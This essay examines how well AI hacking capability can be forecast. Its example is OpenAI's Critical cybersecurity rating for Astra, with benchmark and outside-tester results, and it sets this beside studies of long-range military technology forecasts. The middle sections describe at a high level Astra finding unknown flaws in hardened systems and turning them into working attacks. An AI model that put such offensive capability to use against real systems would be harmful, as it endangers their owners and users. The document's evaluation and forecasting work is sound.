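AI companies and government testers see results before anyone else, so they should be able to give earlier warnings. The clearest example is OpenAI's notice on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first of its kind.

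The warning was correct but late, because Astra already existed and outsiders had less than four weeks before the launch. OpenAI also gave no probability, and "cannot rule out" could describe a chance of 5% or 95%, so we can't judge whether its confidence was justified.

A forecaster could have seen earlier signs in OpenAI's own ratings. Its Deep Research system had reached Medium for cybersecurity by April 2025. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would reach that level during the year, and Metaculus users had given 85%. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical in September. The step from Medium to High therefore took at least ten months, and the next step took about seven. These dates don't form a reliable trend, because OpenAI changed its framework in between and the steps may not be equal in size. Still,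 in spring 2026 the ratings up to then gave good reason to think a Critical rating within a year was quite possible.

The rating rested on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the flaws or their solutions during training. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 newer flaws in the same software, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with far fewer tokens. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

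Outside testers broadly supported the rating. According to Constantin, AISI said that its results on Zero Energy were consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These findings are compatible because the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no standard definition.

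This ambiguity affects how a forecaster should word a question. "Will OpenAI rate a model Critical by September?" is easy to settle from an announcement, but the answer depends partly on the company's judgement and incentives. "Will a model break into fully hardened systems?" is closer to what defenders care about, but someone has to choose the systems in advance. Respondents who thought in 2025 that companies would hide strong hacking results would have given the first question too low a probability, because OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating on its scale and announced the decision before the launch.

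AISI was surprised that models solved Zero Energy so soon, but its earlier expectation is hard to score as a forecast. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, mentioned the surprise only after the Astra models had solved the range, and did not say how long AISI had expected it to remain unsolved or how confident AISI had been. People are also more likely to mention their expectations when they turn out wrong, so a collection of such remarks would make testers look worse at forecasting than they are.

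To build a better record, AISI would need to publish a prediction before testing begins. For example, it might give a 70% chance that no model will complete a new range in any of ten attempts before June 2027. After a dozen such predictions, outsiders could begin to see whether AISI tends to underestimate progress and by how much.

### What old military forecasts got right

Forecasts of AI hacking are too recent to show how well people predict technology over decades, but military planners have made long-term predictions for much longer. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare technology in 2020. The predictions came from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten US Army scientists scored how far each prediction had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely).

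The predictions scored 0.76 on average. Those about cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.94, while those about weapons for attacking visible targets averaged only 0.50. Information technologies scored 0.87 and physical ones 0.65. An earlier study that Kott and Perconti cite found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but less than half of those in other fields were. The study's suggested explanation is that steady improvements in computing were already visible in 1967, which made the forecasts easier.

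The figure of 0.94 is encouraging, but it is very weak evidence that anyone can predict jumps. The experts judged whether a technology was available by 2020, so one that arrived in 2001 counted as much as one that arrived in 2019. A forecaster could have been wrong about the date by almost twenty years and still received full credit.

Forecasts look much less accurate when they are also judged on timing. In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close enough to the predicted year, with an allowed error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made twenty years ahead could therefore be off by up to six years either way. Only 14% of forecasts made eleven or more years ahead met this standard.

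How Kott and Perconti prepared the predictions also affects the result. They left out statements that were too vague to judge, and they removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". That could make a careful forecaster look better or worse than they were. The experts still had to guess what some of the remaining statements meant.

The most serious limitation, as the researchers acknowledge, is that they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who made one safe prediction and missed ten major inventions would get a perfect score. The missed inventions matter most to someone worried about sudden jumps in hacking ability.

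*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) gives a separate argument for trusting long trends. Kott compared weapons from the longbow to the modern tank using a formula based mainly on how much energy each could direct at a target per unit of time and weight. This measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Individual technologies improved quickly and then levelled off, but new ones kept replacing them. Kott concludes that disruptive inventions keep the overall trend steady and that it would flatten without them.

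If AI works the same way, the existing doubling time already reflects occasional breakthroughs, and a forecaster should not speed up the trend every time researchers announce a new training method. But Kott derived the formula from the same weapons it describes, so their closeness to a smooth curve is less surprising. The trend also sped up once. A forecaster in the 1830s using the old rate would have expected firepower to double over the next 60 years, but at the new rate it grew sixteenfold (own arithmetic).

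Kott also mentions a famous failure. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who helped shape American science policy, predicted that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union successfully tested one twelve years later. Bush gave no date, so it is hard to call even this prediction wrong without deciding whether twelve years counts as "many".
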